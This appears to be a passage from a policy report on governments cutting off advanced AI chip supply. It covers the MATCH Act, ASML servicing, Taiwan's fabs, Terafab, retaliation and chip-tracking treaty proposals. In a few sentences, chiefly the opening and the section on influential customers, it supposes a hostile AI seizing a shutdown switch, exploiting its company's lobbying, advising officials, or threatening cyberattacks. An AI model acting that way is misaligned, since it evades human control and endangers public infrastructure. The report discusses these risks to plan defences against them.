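
A hostile AI or a foreign intelligence service that gained control of a remote switch could halt production for everyone. Requiring approval from several people in different organisations would be safer, but it would slow down a legitimate shutdown.

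### Several governments have to agree

Chip supply is easy to cut off and hard to secure because a controller needs every capable supplier to refuse at only one step of production, while the adversary needs a willing supplier at every step. If production has five steps, each under a different government, and the adversary has an independent 50% chance of winning over each government, its chance of winning over all five is about 3% (0.5⁵).

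The actual chance is higher because the governments influence one another. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted many of their controls under American pressure and might drop them if the United States changed its policy.

According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while even the nuclear-related goods that an international group of exporting countries controls have between 6 and 59 each.

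Agreement still takes time. For example, the MATCH Act, the American bill that would restrict sales and servicing of DUV machines in China, would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment. An actor whose computing power grows 2.5-fold a year can add 46% to its stock in 150 days (2.5^(150/365) = 1.46), and it would probably buy faster if it knew a deadline was coming.

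The Dutch government objects strongly to the bill, whose ban on servicing would cover repairs, software updates and training. Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister and the EU trade commissioner have also objected. People's Daily Online is Chinese state media and has a strong incentive to play up a quarrel between allies, but the Dutch objections are real. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

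Inconsistent American policy makes allies less willing to accept lost sales. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's rule on chip exports in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200, while Congress was trying to tighten them. If Dutch ministers expect Washington to reverse itself within a year, they have little reason to give up ASML's sales now.

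### Does ending service help China?

*Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years' experience in lithography, raises another objection to the MATCH Act, which is that it would help China learn to develop its own lithography machines. The engineer estimates that China has about 350 immersion DUV machines, worth more than $25 billion. While ASML services them, it controls much of the technical data they produce. If ASML had to stop, the Chinese toolmaker Aishengna could service the machines, take them apart and learn from data that even the fabs can't see today. The engineer would prefer to let ASML keep selling some DUV models so that Chinese rivals never find a market.

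The point about data is plausible, since ASML improved its machines by observing how they performed in customers' fabs. But China already has the hardware and could physically sacrifice a few machines for study. Ending service would also reduce output in the meantime, by an amount nobody outside the fabs can estimate. That loss should matter more than the engineer's warning to a controller facing an emergency in the next year or two, but the warning matters more in a rivalry lasting 20 years.

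China may also have obtained an EUV machine. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department told ASML it suspected that one had been diverted. ASML denies ever having shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (Shilov, 2026). Somebody else could still have transferred one, though EUV machines are hard to smuggle and even harder to run without ASML's help.

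Spies can steal chipmaking knowledge without moving any machines. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies rated the Dutch chip industry at very high risk of Chinese interference, above the maritime and aerospace industries (James, 2026, *Dutch chip sector at very high risk of Chinese interference*).

### An attack on Taiwan

An adversary that can't get chips may try to stop everyone else from getting them. A state with its own fabs would gain a larger share of the world's computing power if Taiwan's fabs stopped, so a selective cut-off gives it a motive to attack them. It could use a cyberattack on the power grid instead of missiles, because fabs need constant electricity and an outage could ruin wafers at every stage of production.

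Capturing the fabs intact would be of limited use to an adversary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the fabs would not run for long without American and allied equipment and support. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make machines that no Chinese company can fully replace, and the United States could forbid them to help an occupier.

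The Council is responding to proposals that the United States or Taiwan threaten to destroy the fabs if China invades. A 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal recommended such a plan as a deterrent. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, compared destroying the fabs to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in the Second World War. The Council replies that China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, so the fate of the fabs would not change Beijing's decision. It also warns that the threat would damage Taiwanese trust in the United States.

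The argument that captured fabs would soon stop production is persuasive, at least for the most advanced chips. The argument about China's motives would be weaker if its leaders came to believe that AI chips would decide which country dominated the world. An invader could also study the many EUV machines in the fabs, even if the fabs were disabled. ASML had delivered more than 200 of these machines by May 2024, and TSMC had bought more than any other customer.

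A government could also seize fabs on its own territory. If the United States became the reckless actor, it could take over Intel's factories and TSMC's plants in Arizona, and it already controls much of the equipment and software those plants need. It would still depend on the Netherlands for EUV machines and on South Korea for most of its HBM. Those two countries could slow an American programme, but they would be reluctant to try because they depend on the United States for their defence.

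### A customer with influence

The companies most likely to build dangerous AI are among the chip industry's most valuable customers. Cutting one of them off would cost Nvidia or Broadcom billions of dollars in orders unless other customers took the chips, and would alarm investors who had lent money for data centres.

Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power as they grow. Their leaders believe in the benefits of advanced AI, stand to gain a great deal from it and already lobby against regulation. The companies may also use their own systems to influence public opinion, and Barnett cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. Public dependence on AI could make it even harder to restrain, since a government would be threatening a service that millions of people used every day.

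A hostile AI inside such a company could benefit from all this without lobbying itself, because the company's executives would defend their chip supply for ordinary commercial reasons. The AI might also advise officials or help run the supply chain, since governments and chipmakers buy AI services too. Governments could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a cut-off and leaving the decision to people who don't rely on the suspect system.

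Shell companies cause a different delay, because the controller must first find out who is buying. Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed months after American officials became suspicious of the company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers identity checks technically straightforward for a single cloud company. They are harder when a customer splits its work among several providers, because each provider sees only a small part.

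### Musk's chip factory

An AI developer with its own fab could ignore a foundry's refusal to supply it. Elon Musk's Terafab is the most ambitious attempt so far to build one. Its initial cost is $16.8 billion, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). That is about a quarter of TSMC's 2026 capital spending budget. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports that Musk called the 2028 production target "very aggressive" and said it has "big error bars".

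Terafab eventually aims to make a terawatt of computing power a year. That would take 3,500 EUV machines by Patel's estimate of three and a half per gigawatt, or about 1,100 at the faster speed that Live in the Future assumes. ASML's plans would let it make about 110 in 2028. At that rate, Terafab would need ASML's entire output for 10 to 32 years.

Terafab would therefore still depend on the usual toolmakers. Musk says ASML and other suppliers will speed up deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. But even a much smaller factory would weaken a cut-off. Once it was running, a controller could no longer cut off its owner's processors by having TSMC stop supplying them. The controller would have to withhold memory, materials or service, or send officials to the plant. That should be fairly easy in the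 United States if the government is willing, but very hard otherwise.

### Costs and retaliation

The cost of a general halt depends on where it takes place. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips, partly because they use large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A government could therefore order TSMC to stop making AI chips but let it keep making other chips. Phone and computer makers might benefit, because memory companies could switch their HBM lines to ordinary memory. The main losers would be AI companies, their suppliers and users, and investors. Spending on AI is now so large that a halt could easily cause a financial crisis.

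Switching off the fabs themselves would do much wider damage. Taiwanese companies hold 68% of the world market for chipmaking services, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and companies from Apple to General Motors would struggle to make their products without them.

A state can also retaliate against a selective cut-off. In October 2025 China announced a rule, much like the American one, requiring foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for chips at 14 nm or below. ASML's machines use rare-earth magnets to move the mask and wafer, so the rule could have disrupted chip production well beyond China.

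China suspended the rule within weeks as part of a trade truce. The United States suspended its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies under the same truce, which suggests the threat worked. Stockpiles of magnets and gallium, and refineries outside China, would let a controller hold out longer.

An adversary can also retaliate by withholding less advanced chips. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended its order less than two months after issuing it. China would probably respond at least as forcefully to a complete cut-off from AI chips.

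A reckless company could sue, move abroad or threaten to withdraw services its customers need, but it can't stop exports of rare earths. A hostile AI might threaten cyberattacks or worse, so defenders would want to secure power grids and other critical systems before announcing a cut-off.

### Proposals to keep the option open

Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking an asset that governments should preserve. Controls on equipment can prevent new factories in countries that would not cooperate. At a minimum, Barnett would limit the spread of chipmaking equipment to countries likely to accept inspections under a future agreement. Governments could also encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them, which would keep the hardware in large data centres that are easier to find.

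Scher and colleagues turn this idea into treaty rules. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the making of its processor and HBM through packaging, testing and assembly to its installation in a monitored data centre. A factory where such tracking was impossible would have to stop making AI chips. The draft treats buyers and products differently:

- Members could normally buy AI chips from one another.
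- Members could buy equipment for making AI chips only if the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agreed unanimously.
- Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither.

The rule for equipment is stricter because a country that built fabs and then left the agreement could keep making chips for many years. The Council could also cap annual production at a level that let members replace old chips and expand modestly. If tracking failed, the fallback would be a complete ban on new AI chips.

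A unanimity rule would make it very hard for either country to take control of the supply. It would also let China block an ASML shipment to TSMC's plants in Arizona, a veto that no recent American government has been willing to give it.

Taiwan's status would complicate any such treaty because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

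Belfield proposes a looser arrangement, a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. It would begin with a registry that gave each chip its own number, then add random audits and later security features in the chips.

Those features may arrive too late. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. A programme that began now would finish between about 2032 and 2034, when Chinese EUV machines might be approaching volume production. Physical inspections could start much sooner because they need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

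Keeping chipmaking concentrated enough to cut off an adversary conflicts with efforts to spread it out so that one earthquake or war can't stop production. The US Congress provided $52.7 billion in 2022 to rebuild the American chip industry. Chatham House wants America's partners to diversify too, because it thinks a system is harder to corrupt or bring down when nobody controls every layer.

The conflict is smaller if the new fabs are in countries that would join a cut-off. TSMC's Arizona plants meet that condition, but they also give Washington more control, which is a drawback if an adversary has won over the US government. Fabs in Japan and Europe would spread control more widely, but more governments would then have to agree to a cut-off. The Netherlands could still stop the fabs from expanding as long as they all needed ASML's machines and spare parts.
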